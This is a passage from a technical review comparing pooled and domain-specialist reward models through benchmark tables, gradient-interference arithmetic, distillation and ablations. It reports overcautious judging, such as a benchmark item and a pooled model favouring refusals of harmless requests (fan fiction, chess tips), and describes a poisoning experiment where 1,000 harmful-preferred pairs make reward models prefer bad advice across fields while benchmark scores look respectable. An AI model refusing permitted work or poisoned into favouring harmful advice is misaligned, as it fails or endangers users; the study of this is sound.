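Pan compares the small reasoning specialist with SteerLM-RM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores 90.6 on the same section. The comparison favors the small model, which sees both answers at once, while the official procedure has a reward model score them separately. RewardBench may also overstate SteerLM-RM's ability. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 88.8 on RewardBench but 52.5 on RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50. Matching it on RewardBench therefore does not prove that a model judges math or code well. The comparison with Pan's own pooled model is more reliable because both designs used the same test format.

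There is a strong reason to train reward models specifically for math, since correctness there depends on facts that a taste for good writing doesn't supply, but their results outside math are less encouraging. The *Skill-RM* paper by Chen and colleagues reproduces results on IF-RewardBench, which tests how well a reward model ranks answers by whether they follow instructions. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation to the correct one. Qwen2.5-Math-RM scores 0.050, and the pooled Skywork model, with 8 billion parameters, scores 0.133. Skill-RM scores 0.524 with criteria written for instruction following. A router that sent instruction-following prompts to the math model would get almost random rankings, and sending them to the pooled scalar model would not be much better.

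A reward model specialized for math now has to compete with general models that are strong in math. ReasonGRM, a generative reward model built on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ, scores 94.7 on RM-Bench's math domain. Chen and colleagues trained it on the general Skywork set of 80,000 preference pairs, with no separate model for math. It scores 80.3 on code, so a code specialist would have more room to improve on it. The best-of-10 tests in *Skill-RM* show the same pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Skill-RM picks a correct answer 97.8% of the time, and a perfect judge could reach only 97.9% with the same candidates. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, a perfect judge would still do much better than Skill-RM. In many such cases, however, running tests can show whether a program is correct, so a code specialist would also have to compete with a verifier.

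General models also increasingly do what specialist models do. Jiao and colleagues trained reward models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on a mixture of general, math and code preference data. They worry that a judge asked to consider everything at once examines nothing closely, which is roughly what people fear from a pooled reward model. They keep the pooled data but change how the model judges. For each prompt, the model first selects a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and sketches possible problems. It then rereads the answers with those problems in mind.

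### Other differences between the entries

Pooled models trained on the same data can differ on leaderboards by more than anyone hopes to gain from specialists. *PoEM* describes five smaller Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 and trained on the same preference data as the 8-billion-parameter Llama version. They score between 61 and 76 on RewardBench 2, while the larger model scores 84.1. Size explains some of this difference but not all. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version trails the Llama version of the same size by 10.2 points on RM-Bench.

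The base model also affects which domains a reward model is good at. On RewardBench 2, the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork versions score about the same in math (77.0 and 77.6) but differ by 16.3 points in precise instruction following. *ReasonGRM* lists two 32-billion-parameter generative reward models from another project, RM-R1. In RM-Bench's math domain, the one built on an ordinary Qwen model scores 80.2, while the one built on a Qwen model that had learned to reason from a DeepSeek model scores 91.8.

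Training data still affect how reward models rank answers, in ways that the averages don't show. *PoEM* tests how well other reward models predict the scores that the large Skywork model gives to different answers to the same prompt. The best of the smaller models in the same family explains 84% of the variation, and the best of nine reward models from other groups explains 43%. Models trained on the same pairs thus rank answers similarly, although some are much less accurate, and a router would gain little by choosing among them. Reward models trained on different data disagree more, but disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is right about math.

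The older tests also leave little room for improvement at the top. In the original RewardBench paper, the leading model scored 97.3 on reasoning and 76.8 on hard chat. Sun and colleagues list Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 99.6 and 90.4, so a reward model specialized for reasoning could beat its reasoning score by at most 0.4 points. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the benchmark as close to saturated and warns that its design favors reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

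RewardBench 2 leaves more room for improvement in most domains, but not in safety. At 96.7%, the Skywork model gets about 15 of the 450 safety prompts wrong, and some of those may be errors in the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six safety items after review. In one, a user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The benchmark counts a refusal on copyright grounds as right and a short piece of fan fiction as wrong. A specialist safety reward model that prefers the refusal gains a point on this item, and a policy trained with it may learn to refuse harmless requests.

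## Training on the same data, as one model or as three

Leaderboard entries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of pooling. In October 2026, Su and colleagues published a comparison that removes most of these differences. For each of two base models, they trained a math, a code and a safety specialist, then trained one pooled model on the same 74,086 preference pairs.

There are 25,000 pairs for math, 24,201 for code and 24,885 for safety. A verifier had filtered nearly all the math pairs. Many of the code pairs concern efficiency, security or readability as well as correctness. The safety pairs include both harmful requests and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse.

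All the reward models are generative and write a critique before picking A or B. Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several judgments of the same pair and learns to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. A judgment scores well if its verdict is right and it follows the required format. Of the two base models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned to reason at length from a larger DeepSeek model.

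### Scores on the four benchmarks

In this table, each specialist score comes from the specialist for that row's domain. The routing used dataset labels, so the scores include no routing errors.

| Benchmark and domain | Test items | Qwen specialist | Qwen pooled | DeepSeek specialist | DeepSeek pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench math | 4,761 | 65.2 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| RM-Bench code | 2,052 | 56.4 | 53.7 | 61.9 | 58.6 |
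| RM-Bench safety | 3,969 | 96.1 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| RewardBench math | 447 | 89.0 | 83.7 | 96.4 | 92.6 |
| RewardBench code | 984 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 93.8 |
| RewardBench safety | 740 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench 2 math | 183 | 62.8 | 47.0 | 78.7 | 74.3 |
| RewardBench 2 safety | 450 | 84.7 | 76.2 | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| JudgeBench math | 90 | 77.8 | 62.2 | 82.2 | 72.2 |
| JudgeBench code | 73 | 61.6 | 53.4 | 68.5 | 65.8 |

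The RewardBench 2 scores are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard. Su and colleagues count a prompt as correct only if the right answer wins three separate comparisons, one against each wrong answer, so random guessing scores 12.5%.

The specialists win 19 of the 20 comparisons. With four more benchmarks, the study has 16 combinations of benchmark and domain for each base model. On Qwen, the specialists lead in 15 of them and their average is 6.0 points higher. On DeepSeek, they lead in 13 and their average is 2.4 points higher.

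All four exceptions are in safety. The pooled Qwen model leads by 0.6 points on the PKU-SafeRLHF test. The pooled DeepSeek model leads by two prompts on RewardBench 2, 1.1 points on the RMB benchmark and 2.0 points on RMB's best-of-n version. Chance could easily produce leads of about this size, so it is safest to treat the two designs as tied on these tests.

JudgeBench shows some of the largest gaps and has the fewest items. Its math and code subsets here have 90 and 73 items, more than the 56 and 42 in the 350-pair set, presumably because they include a second set of JudgeBench pairs. On DeepSeek, the math specialist leads by ten points, with 74 correct verdicts against 65, and the code specialist leads with 50 against 48. If the two math scores are independent, the 95% interval for the math gap is ±12 points.

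The larger subsets give better evidence. On RewardBench math, the DeepSeek specialist gets 431 of 447 pairs right and the pooled model gets 414, a gap of 3.8 ± 3.0 points. On RewardBench 2 math, the Qwen specialist gets 115 of 183 prompts right and the pooled model gets 86, a gap of 15.8 ± 10.1 points. On RM-Bench, the specialists lead by 2.2 to 3.3 points in every domain on both base models. But these comparisons involve only two pooled models, one per base, and a single poor training run could lower all of that model's scores.

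### How training on one domain changes another

Su and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to interference, which they explain with a short calculation. Suppose a reward model trains on math and safety together. Each domain has its own loss and a weight λ. The gradient g of a loss is the direction in which changing the model's weights raises that loss fastest. A training step of size η moves the weights against the weighted sum of the gradients:

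step = −η × (λ(math) g(math) + λ(safety) g(safety))

For a small step, the change in the math loss is approximately the dot product of the math gradient and the step. (To get a dot product, multiply the matching components and add the results.)

change in math loss ≈ −η × (λ(math) |g(math)|² + λ(safety) g(math) · g(safety))

The first term in the brackets is never negative, so the math data always push the math loss down. The sign of the second term depends on the dot product of the two gradients. If the dot product is positive, the safety data also help lower the math loss. If it is negative, they push the math loss up, and the loss rises overall when this effect outweighs the first term. Each additional domain adds another such term to the formula.

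Take a model with only two weights, a step size of 0.1 and a weight of 0.5 on each domain. Here are two possible updates:

| | Math gradient | Safety gradient | Dot product | Change in math loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Second update | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | −2 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

A specialist trained only on math would lower its math loss by 0.10 in either update. In the first, the pooled model lowers its math loss by more than that, because safety pushes the first weight in the same direction as math. In the second, safety pushes that weight the other way, and the pooled model's math loss rises. The average of the math and safety losses still falls by 0.05, so a developer who watched only the average would see steady progress.

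The domain weights can change this outcome. In the second update, a weight of 0.7 on math and 0.3 on safety lowers both losses, but only by 0.01 each.

The formula explains how interference could arise but doesn't show that it did, and Su and colleagues did not measure the dot products in their own runs. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such measurements for models that handle images and text. During mixed reinforcement learning, the gradients for different capabilities repeatedly pointed in conflicting directions. Those models were policies, so the result makes interference in reward models more plausible but doesn't prove it.

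Su and colleagues also blame the reward, which depends on the final verdict and so gives every step of a critique the same credit. This can't explain the gap by itself, because the specialists trained on the same kind of reward.

### Adding the domains one at a time

For the DeepSeek base model, Su and colleagues list RewardBench scores in rows labeled "+Math", "+Code" and "+Safety". These rows appear to be cumulative rather than results for three separate specialists. The last row matches the pooled model's scores exactly, and the code specialist's score on code, 94.8, is not in the table.

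| Trained on | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 86.6 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Math | 96.4 | 91.6 | 68.9 |
| Math and code | 94.0 | 93.4 | 68.0 |
| Math, code and safety | 92.6 | 93.8 | 82.2 |

Read this way, the table shows both interference and benefit between domains. Adding code and safety data to the math data lowers the math score by 3.8 points and raises the code score by 2.2. Training on math alone had already raised the code score by 4.8 points, a larger gain than the one from adding code and safety data.

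A second set of results complicates the story for math. It averages four benchmarks per domain and includes another model trained only on math:

| Trained on | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain separately (the specialists) | 86.9 | 74.0 | 76.4 |
| Math | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| Math and code | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Math, code and safety | 81.8 | 71.7 | 75.2 |

The models in the first two rows were both trained only on math, yet their math scores differ by 3.0 points. The gap between the math specialist and the pooled model is 5.1 points, so more than half of it existed before data from any other domain was added. Adding code then raised the math score by 0.8 points, and adding safety lowered it by 3.0, for a net drop of 2.1 points.

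This also affects how to read the RewardBench table. Its math row comes from the specialist, so the fall from 96.4 to 94.0 reflects both the code data and whatever made the two math-only runs differ, which could be chance or a difference in training length. A model that learned only from the math specialist, by the method described next, also stopped at 84.1, which hints at a cause common to this series of runs.

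### Distilling three specialists into one model

Su and colleagues propose a way to train specialists and still end up with one reward model. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Here the student has three teachers, and they respond to judgments that the student itself has written:

1. Train the three specialists separately, then freeze them.
2. Start the student from the same base model. In each round, give it 128 pairs, split evenly among the domains, and have it write eight judgments of each.
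3. Send each judgment to the specialist for its domain. The specialist writes nothing itself. For each token in the student's judgment, it gives the probability that it would have written that token at that point.
4. Take the logarithm of the specialist's probability divided by the student's. If the specialist gives a token 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the signal is 0.69 and the student becomes more likely to write it. If the numbers are 0.05 and 0.5, the signal is −2.30 and the student becomes less likely to.
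5. Multiply each signal by a weight that gives the domains equal influence.
6. Update the student and repeat, for up to 1,000 rounds.

The student is trained without being shown which answer in a pair was better. It gets a signal on every token of its critique, whereas GRPO gives one reward for the whole judgment.

The weights in step 5 correct for the length of the judgments. Each weight is the domain's target share, one third, divided by its actual share of the tokens (63% for math, 22% for code and 15% for safety). The weights are about 0.53 for math, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety, so a safety token counts more than four times as much as a math token. Without this correction, the largest losses were 9.6 points on JudgeBench code, or seven items, and 6.2 points on RewardBench 2 safety.

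The specialists also receive a short list of criteria for their domain before scoring the student's tokens. The safety list includes a warning that a refusal is not automatically the safer answer. The student doesn't receive these lists and has to learn the criteria from the specialists' probabilities. Adding the lists raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, and the student's judgments grew from about 3,500 to 4,400 tokens.

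In one published example, a user asks how to destroy an opponent in chess. The pooled model ranked an answer that declined to help and praised sportsmanship above one that recommended controlling the center and developing the pieces. The distilled model reversed that ranking. In a math example, the pooled model chose a wrong solution partly because it was shorter, while the distilled model detected the faulty factorization. Su and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases are weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

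Across all 16 combinations of benchmark and domain, distillation recovered two thirds of the specialists' lead on Qwen. On DeepSeek, the distilled model averaged 76.1, against 75.1 for the specialists and 72.7 for the pooled model. Its advantage over the specialists came mostly from safety, where the criteria had helped most. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it trailed the specialists by 0.9 points in math and 0.2 in code.

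### Whether the pooled model had a fair chance

The pooled model had the same base models, pairs and rewards as the specialists, but Su and colleagues describe the length correction and the criteria only as parts of distillation. On the 12 combinations tested, the pooled DeepSeek model averages 76.2 and the specialists 79.1. The distilled model scores 79.5 with both additions, 77.6 without the length correction and about 77.8 without the criteria. With either one missing, distillation closes only about half of the gap between the pooled model and the specialists.

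A pooled model could use both additions without any specialists. The length correction improved the distilled model by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety, and the pooled model trails the specialists by 2.3 and 1.2 points in those domains. If the correction helped the pooled model as much, it would close both gaps. It would probably not help in math, which already had the largest share of tokens.

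Compute is harder to assess because the paper gives no training length for the specialists or the pooled model. If every run had the same number of steps, each specialist saw about three times as many pairs from its own domain as the pooled model did. However, Su and colleagues report that the pooled model's RM-Bench math score leveled off below the specialist's, so more steps at the same settings might not have helped. The distilled model certainly required more total compute, since the three specialists had to be trained first and its own training could cover 128,000 pairs, or 1.7 passes over the data.

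The Qwen results are another reason to be suspicious of the pooled run. After training, the pooled model scored 57.8 on JudgeBench, while the untrained base model scored 57.9. On RMB's safety pairs, the pooled model scored 72.2, down from the base model's 78.4, although a third of its training data concerned safety. The safety specialist scored 79.0. Severe interference could explain the pooled model's scores, but so could poor training settings, and one run isn't enough to tell them apart.

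### Scalar reward models point the other way

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained scalar reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama on different parts of one human-labeled dataset. These are the RM-Bench scores of three models trained on one part each and a fourth trained on all three parts:

| Trained on | Samples | Chat | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
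| General | 18,638 | 71.9 | 79.8 | 63.1 |
| Science and math | 4,918 | 70.9 | 79.9 | 68.5 |
| Code | 8,857 | 67.3 | 71.4 | 65.5 |
| All three | 32,413 | 75.4 | 84.5 | 69.3 |

The pooled model beats each specialist in its own domain, by 3.5 points in chat, 4.6 in math and 3.8 in code. It also gets 28 of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs right, while the code specialist gets 23. The pooled model trains on much more data than any specialist, but a developer who owned the whole dataset would have the same advantage when training a single model.

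The code specialist may have learned its labels well but scored poorly because the benchmarks test something else. Wang and colleagues had asked the people labeling code to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmarks reward only correct programs. The specialist scored 94.0 on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the right answer has the richer style, and 52.2 on the hard ones. If this explanation is right, pooling helped by diluting a preference for style that the benchmark penalizes, and a developer who wanted readable code might prefer the specialist.

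In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) studied specialization within code. They collected more than 350,000 preference pairs on five qualities of a program and trained 8-billion-parameter scalar models, some on one quality and others on all five. Most of the pooled model's training examples included an instruction naming the quality to judge, and its main scores were measured with such instructions too. They also trained a pooled model without the instructions.

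| Quality judged | Specialist | Pooled, with instructions | Pooled, without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90.3 | 91.8 | 90.6 |
| Speed | 82.7 | 83.7 | 80.8 |
| Memory use | 83.7 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Readability | 71.1 | 86.1 | 82.1 |
| Security | 87.3 | 93.3 | 91.9 |

The pooled model outperforms the separate models on every quality when it is given instructions, and by 15 points on readability. Without instructions, it does worse only on speed. Specifying which quality to judge therefore helps, and an instruction can do this for a single model. However, the five qualities are not separate prompt domains, and skill at judging one kind of program should transfer to another more easily than skill at judging algebra transfers to judging safety.

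The pooled model's advantage comes partly from having more data. Paul and colleagues removed that difference in a test on programming languages by training every model on 50,000 pairs. A Python specialist scored 86.0 on Python, against 85.2 for a model trained on all eight languages. A Java specialist also led the eight-language model by 0.8 points on Java. Both leads are small, given that the eight-language model had seen far fewer pairs in either language. A model trained on several widely used languages beat the Java specialist on Java by 0.5 points.

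When Paul and colleagues merged the weights of their five scalar specialists after training, the merged model averaged 77.1, compared with 87.9 for the pooled model without instructions. They suspect the specialists had learned different score scales, which the Bradley-Terry loss permits. Pan's attempt to merge small specialists also failed, so the success of distillation doesn't extend to averaging weights.

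The disagreement extends beyond scalar and generative models. Pan's specialists, which were neither conventional scalar models nor judges that write critiques, beat a pooled model of the same size. *DMoERM* (2024) also found that specialists did better. Reward models for role-play, casual conversation and creative text scored 56.7%, 54.3% and 58.1% on their own categories, while a model trained on all three scored 52.0%, 51.5% and 54.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so none of these models had learned its task well, and the result may not hold for stronger ones.

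The two studies that favor pooling used either a much larger base model or several times as many pairs as Su and colleagues. A larger model could learn different domains with less interference, and more varied data could strengthen transfer between them. None of these studies compares the two designs while varying model size and training method separately, so either could explain the disagreement.

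Reinforcement learning on mixed data can also do at least as well as training on each domain separately. *Maco-RL* (2026) compares one agent trained on three kinds of task, including software engineering and terminal work, with three specialist agents. The mixed agent averaged 68.4% and the specialists 64.3%, with almost the same number of training tokens and slightly fewer GPU-hours for the mixed agent. The scoring favored the specialists, since each could use its best checkpoint while the mixed agent had to use one checkpoint for all three tasks. These agents are policies, not reward models, but the comparison accounts for compute, unlike the one by Su and colleagues.

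## Adding and removing one domain's data

Few developers train both a pooled model and separate domain models to compare them. More often they run an ablation, in which they train a pooled model on all their data, train it again without one source, and compare the scores. Removing the code pairs, for example, can show whether they were improving the model's accuracy on code and whether they were lowering its accuracy on math.

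An ablation can't show whether a separate model would do better. Suppose a pooled model scores 70 on code and 80 on math, and a second run without the code pairs scores 64 and 82. Including the code pairs then raises the code score by six points and lowers the math score by two. A specialist trained only on the code pairs might score 66 on code, or 75. Either score would fit these results, because neither run trained on code alone. A math specialist wouldn't necessarily gain the two points either, since it would also go without the chat and safety pairs, which may have been raising the math score.

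### Two datasets, alone and combined

Malik and colleagues trained 120 scalar reward models for the RewardBench 2 paper, varying the base model, the training settings and the data. They used two datasets. The Tulu mix has 270,000 pairs, in which GPT-4o chose the better answer, and the Skywork set has 80,000 selected pairs. Both cover several domains, so neither is a specialist's dataset, but their strengths differ. For each combination of base model and data, the paper lists the best model from all the runs. This table averages those scores over the five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

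| Trained on | Factuality | Precise instruction following | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 72.8 | 36.1 | 63.2 | 81.9 | 73.7 | 57.6 | 64.2 |
| Skywork | 61.9 | 37.1 | 63.0 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 59.9 | 66.6 |
| Both | 74.8 | 41.3 | 63.1 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |

The Skywork data helped with focus and safety, and the Tulu data helped with factuality. The Tulu dataset is more than three times as large, which could explain some of its lead on factuality but can't explain Skywork's lead on focus and safety.

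Combining the datasets gave the best average for all five base models, by 1.5 to 8.8 points over the better single dataset. However, the Skywork data alone beat the combination on focus with all five models and on safety with four. Interference between the datasets would produce this pattern, but so would the low weight of the Skywork pairs, which make up only 23% of the combined data.

The same results allow a rough comparison with routing, in which a developer keeps the two single-dataset models for each base and sends each domain to whichever scored higher on it. Routing would average 69.2, against 70.3 for the combined model. It would score less than a point higher on two of the base models and about six points lower on Qwen. Like the leaderboard estimate, this one overstates how well routing would do. The combined model's advantage comes mainly from ties, where neither dataset did well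 alone.

### When the base model supplies the skill

Averaged over the five base models, the math score barely depends on the data. It depends a good deal on the base model:

| Base model | Average, Tulu | Average, Skywork | Average, both | Math, Tulu | Math, Skywork | Math, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 57.9 | 62.8 |
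| Tulu 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 61.7 | 57.9 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 64.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Tulu 70B SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 | 65.6 | – | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 | – | – | 69.9 |

The three small Tulu models are successive training stages of one model, which is derived from Llama 3.1 8B. With the combined data, switching among the five small base models changes the math score by up to 13.7 points and the factuality score by at most 3.1. Switching datasets on a fixed base model changes math by 4 to 7 points and factuality by 11 to 16.

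The Qwen reward model leads the best 70-billion-parameter one in math by only 131 prompts to 128, which could easily be luck. With the Tulu data alone, it falls behind Tulu 70B. Still, the preference data can't explain why it matches models ten times its size, because they all shared that data. Much of the skill was there before any instruction tuning. With the same combined data, the pretrained Qwen 7B scored 68.3 in math and the pretrained Llama 8B scored 61.2.

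More preference training can even lower a reward model's math score. At one learning rate, the Qwen reward model trained on Tulu data scored 70.5 in math after one pass, 64.5 after two and 61.2 after three.

Scores in other domains also depend on the base model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same preference data and searched for a good learning rate for each. Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best one of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. They also compared several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On safety, the reward model built on the pretrained version scored 64.7, and one built on the Tulu fine-tuned version scored 84.9. On reasoning, reward models built on the Hermes and Tulu fine-tuned versions scored 74.0 and 85.8.

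Some reward models that look like domain specialists are strong because of their base model. A reward model that starts from a math-trained language model and then trains on math preference pairs may judge math well only because of the base model's training. Testing this requires comparing reward models that share a base model and differ only in whether they trained on the math pairs.

Differences between base models give a developer one real reason to keep several reward models. Trained on the same combined set of pairs, the small Llama model scores 89.6 on safety and Qwen 79.8, while Qwen leads by 9.9 points in math and 11.2 in ties. Using the better of these two pooled models in each domain would give an average of 76.4, about the same as the 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model.

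### Removing one source at a time

Jiao and colleagues ran a true leave-one-out test on their branch-and-rethink reward models, which pick a few criteria and then reread the answers. The full training mix has four sources. Skywork and HelpSteer3 are broad preference datasets, and Skywork is the only one with dedicated safety data. Math-Step-DPO has 10,000 pairs that turn on single steps of a solution, and Code-Preference-Pairs has 8,000 pairs about programs. The table gives the points lost when each source is missing:

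| Source removed | RewardBench, 14B model | RM-Bench, 14B model | RMB, 14B model | RMB, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Math-Step-DPO | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RMB covers 49 everyday scenarios, and harmlessness makes up half of its score. Jiao and colleagues conclude from the 5.0-point loss that a reward model needs explicit safety training. That is plausible, but removing HelpSteer3 lowered the score nearly as much, and the ablation includes only overall scores. If the whole loss came from harmlessness, accuracy there fell by ten points. If the loss was spread evenly, the model was just missing a large, good dataset, since Skywork has ten times as many pairs as the code source.

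Training length can't explain the losses. Every run took 400 steps of 128 pairs, so removing a source changed the data mixture but not the amount of training.

The small loss for code doesn't show that a reward model can do without code data, because the other sources also contain code. To train their own specialists, Su and colleagues took 5,004 code pairs from HelpSteer3 and 5,525 from a Skywork mixture, but only 723 math pairs from the two combined. Removing Code-Preference-Pairs therefore probably left plenty of code data in the pool, while removing Math-Step-DPO took out most of the math.

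Removing a data source raised a score only once, when the 8B model gained 0.1 points on RewardBench without the code source. If interference were strong enough to lower the overall scores, removing sources would have raised them, though a gain in one domain could still have been offset by a loss in another.

### A thousand bad pairs from one field

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026), Puri and Prakash added bad data, rather than removing good data as an ablation does, and measured how far the damage spread. They started with two finished reward models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, and trained each on 1,000 pairs from a single field, medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer marked as better.

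In one medical pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The sound answer tells the parent to have the child seen that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. The answers in each pair were similar in length and tone. The 799 test pairs covered eight fields. One language model wrote the training pairs and another wrote the test pairs, so the reward models couldn't succeed by recognizing a writer's style.

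As a control, Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as better. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each Llama version scored the harmful answer higher:

| Field tested | Before training | Politeness control | Bad medical pairs | Bad financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0 | 22 | 99 | 97 |
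| Financial | 0 | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Legal | 0 | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Career | 0 | 9 | 86 | 98 |
| Home safety | 0 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| Sports | 0 | 10 | 95 | 98 |
| Technology and security | 0 | 6 | 86 | 98 |
| Relationships | 0 | 2 | 55 | 90 |
| All pairs | 0 | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |

The Qwen3 version's results were similar, at 91.5% and 95.7% overall. The effect was weaker on questions less like everyday advice. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do with one wish, the Llama version scored the harmful answer higher 17% of the time after training on the medical pairs and 37% after training on the financial ones.

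This would barely have shown up on a standard benchmark. The Llama version's RewardBench 2 average fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after the financial pairs and to 78.5 after the medical ones, still above the untouched Qwen3 version's 77.9. Its safety score fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points, respectively, but even the lower score, 85.3, would look respectable on a leaderboard. Puri and Prakash infer that the models had learned to prefer plausible bad advice rather than harm in general.

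They also traced how the reversal happens. The score rises as the angle between the model's internal state and a fixed direction gets smaller. In the original Llama version, the average sound answer was 14.9 degrees closer to that direction than the average harmful one. Training on politeness cut this lead to 1.2 degrees. Training on harmful pairs reversed it, leaving harmful answers 1.1 to 1.4 degrees closer. Most of the lead was gone after 10 of the 63 training steps, but at that point the model still preferred the sound answer in over 90% of pairs.

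### Faults in a pool, and specialists outside their field

These results suggest that if a careless labeling team or an attacker corrupts a pooled model's medical pairs, its legal and home safety judgments may go wrong too, because they use the same weights. Separate domain models would confine the fault to the medical model, provided the router sent it only medical prompts.

However, the danger would be smaller in an ordinary pool than in this experiment. Puri and Prakash trained on the bad pairs alone, after all other training had finished. In a pool the size of the one Su and colleagues used, 1,000 bad pairs would be about 1.3% of the data, and correct pairs from other fields would train the model in the opposite direction.

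It is uncertain how much that would help, because the evidence on dilution comes from language models, not reward models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that the spread of bad behavior depended on the share of incorrect data in the mix, and that further training on 200 benign examples suppressed it completely. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that a model trained on a mix of good and bad data can behave well in general but badly in contexts that resemble the bad data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that dilution can sometimes strengthen the effect of poisoned examples. A developer who relies on dilution should test the pooled model in each field with pairs like those of Puri and Prakash, because an average across fields may hide a fault in one of them.

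The politeness control matters more for specialist reward models, because a developer might make one in a similar way, by training a good general reward model further on harmless pairs from one field. The control's error rate on the test pairs rose from zero to 9.5%, and to 19.4% when Puri and Prakash updated all the weights instead of a small added set. Some of this increase may come from the control data, whose politer answers were also vaguer and more reassuring, as the harmful test answers tended to be.

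The control also lost much of its ability to separate good answers from bad in fields it hadn't trained on. Across all eight fields, the average score gap between the sound and the harmful answer fell from 37.1 to 3.0. Rescaling the scores would not restore this ability, because the average gap also fell from 2.8 to 1.3 times its standard deviation across answer pairs.

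## What the Llama and Nemotron reports show

Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, then a single reward model for Llama 3 a year later. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA used one large generative reward model for preferences and verifiers for tasks with checkable answers. The Llama and Nemotron reports mostly record what experienced developers chose, and seldom compare the choice with an alternative. The Llama 2 report is the most informative, because Meta tested each of its reward models on the other's domain.

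### Why Meta trained two reward models

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes conflict, which can make it hard for one model to judge both well. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb might be what the user asked for, but a safety reviewer would reject them. A single model would have to pick the better answer and also recognize which prompts are adversarial.

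Meta collected helpfulness and safety labels separately. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different versions of the chat model, and rated how much better the preferred one was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Helpfulness annotators judged how well an answer met the request. Safety annotators wrote adversarial prompts and followed different guidelines. The two groups could therefore rank the same pair of answers differently and both be right under their own guidelines. A scalar model trained on all their labels would have to infer from the prompt which guidelines applied.

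Touvron and colleagues publish two answers that their helpfulness and safety reward models score very differently, on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation of how people set up Ponzi schemes scored 0.98 on helpfulness and 0.21 on safety. A refusal to help a dealer sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 on helpfulness and 0.95 on safety. These cases are a good argument for giving each answer two scores, but one multi-objective model could supply both, so the case for two separate models depends on whether they are more accurate.

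### What went into each model

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and added about 1.5 million from public datasets. Neither reward model trained on a single domain:

| | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Main data | All of Meta's helpfulness comparisons | All of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data |
| Other data | An equal part sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets | Meta's and public helpfulness data, as 10% of the mix |
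| Change to the loss | A margin that grows with the strength of the preference | An extra term for telling safe answers from unsafe ones |

Touvron and colleagues chose these mixes after extensive experiments. The 10% of helpfulness data made the safety model better at comparing two safe answers, and 47% of the safety comparisons are of that kind. They also saw no harm from adding the public datasets, although those contain other models' answers and cover tasks such as summarization. The best specialized reward models Meta found were therefore trained on partly pooled data, and a developer who divides the data strictly by domain may get worse ones.

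The changes to the loss also matter for the comparison. The margin m makes the model separate clear pairs by more:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(r(better) − r(worse) − m)))

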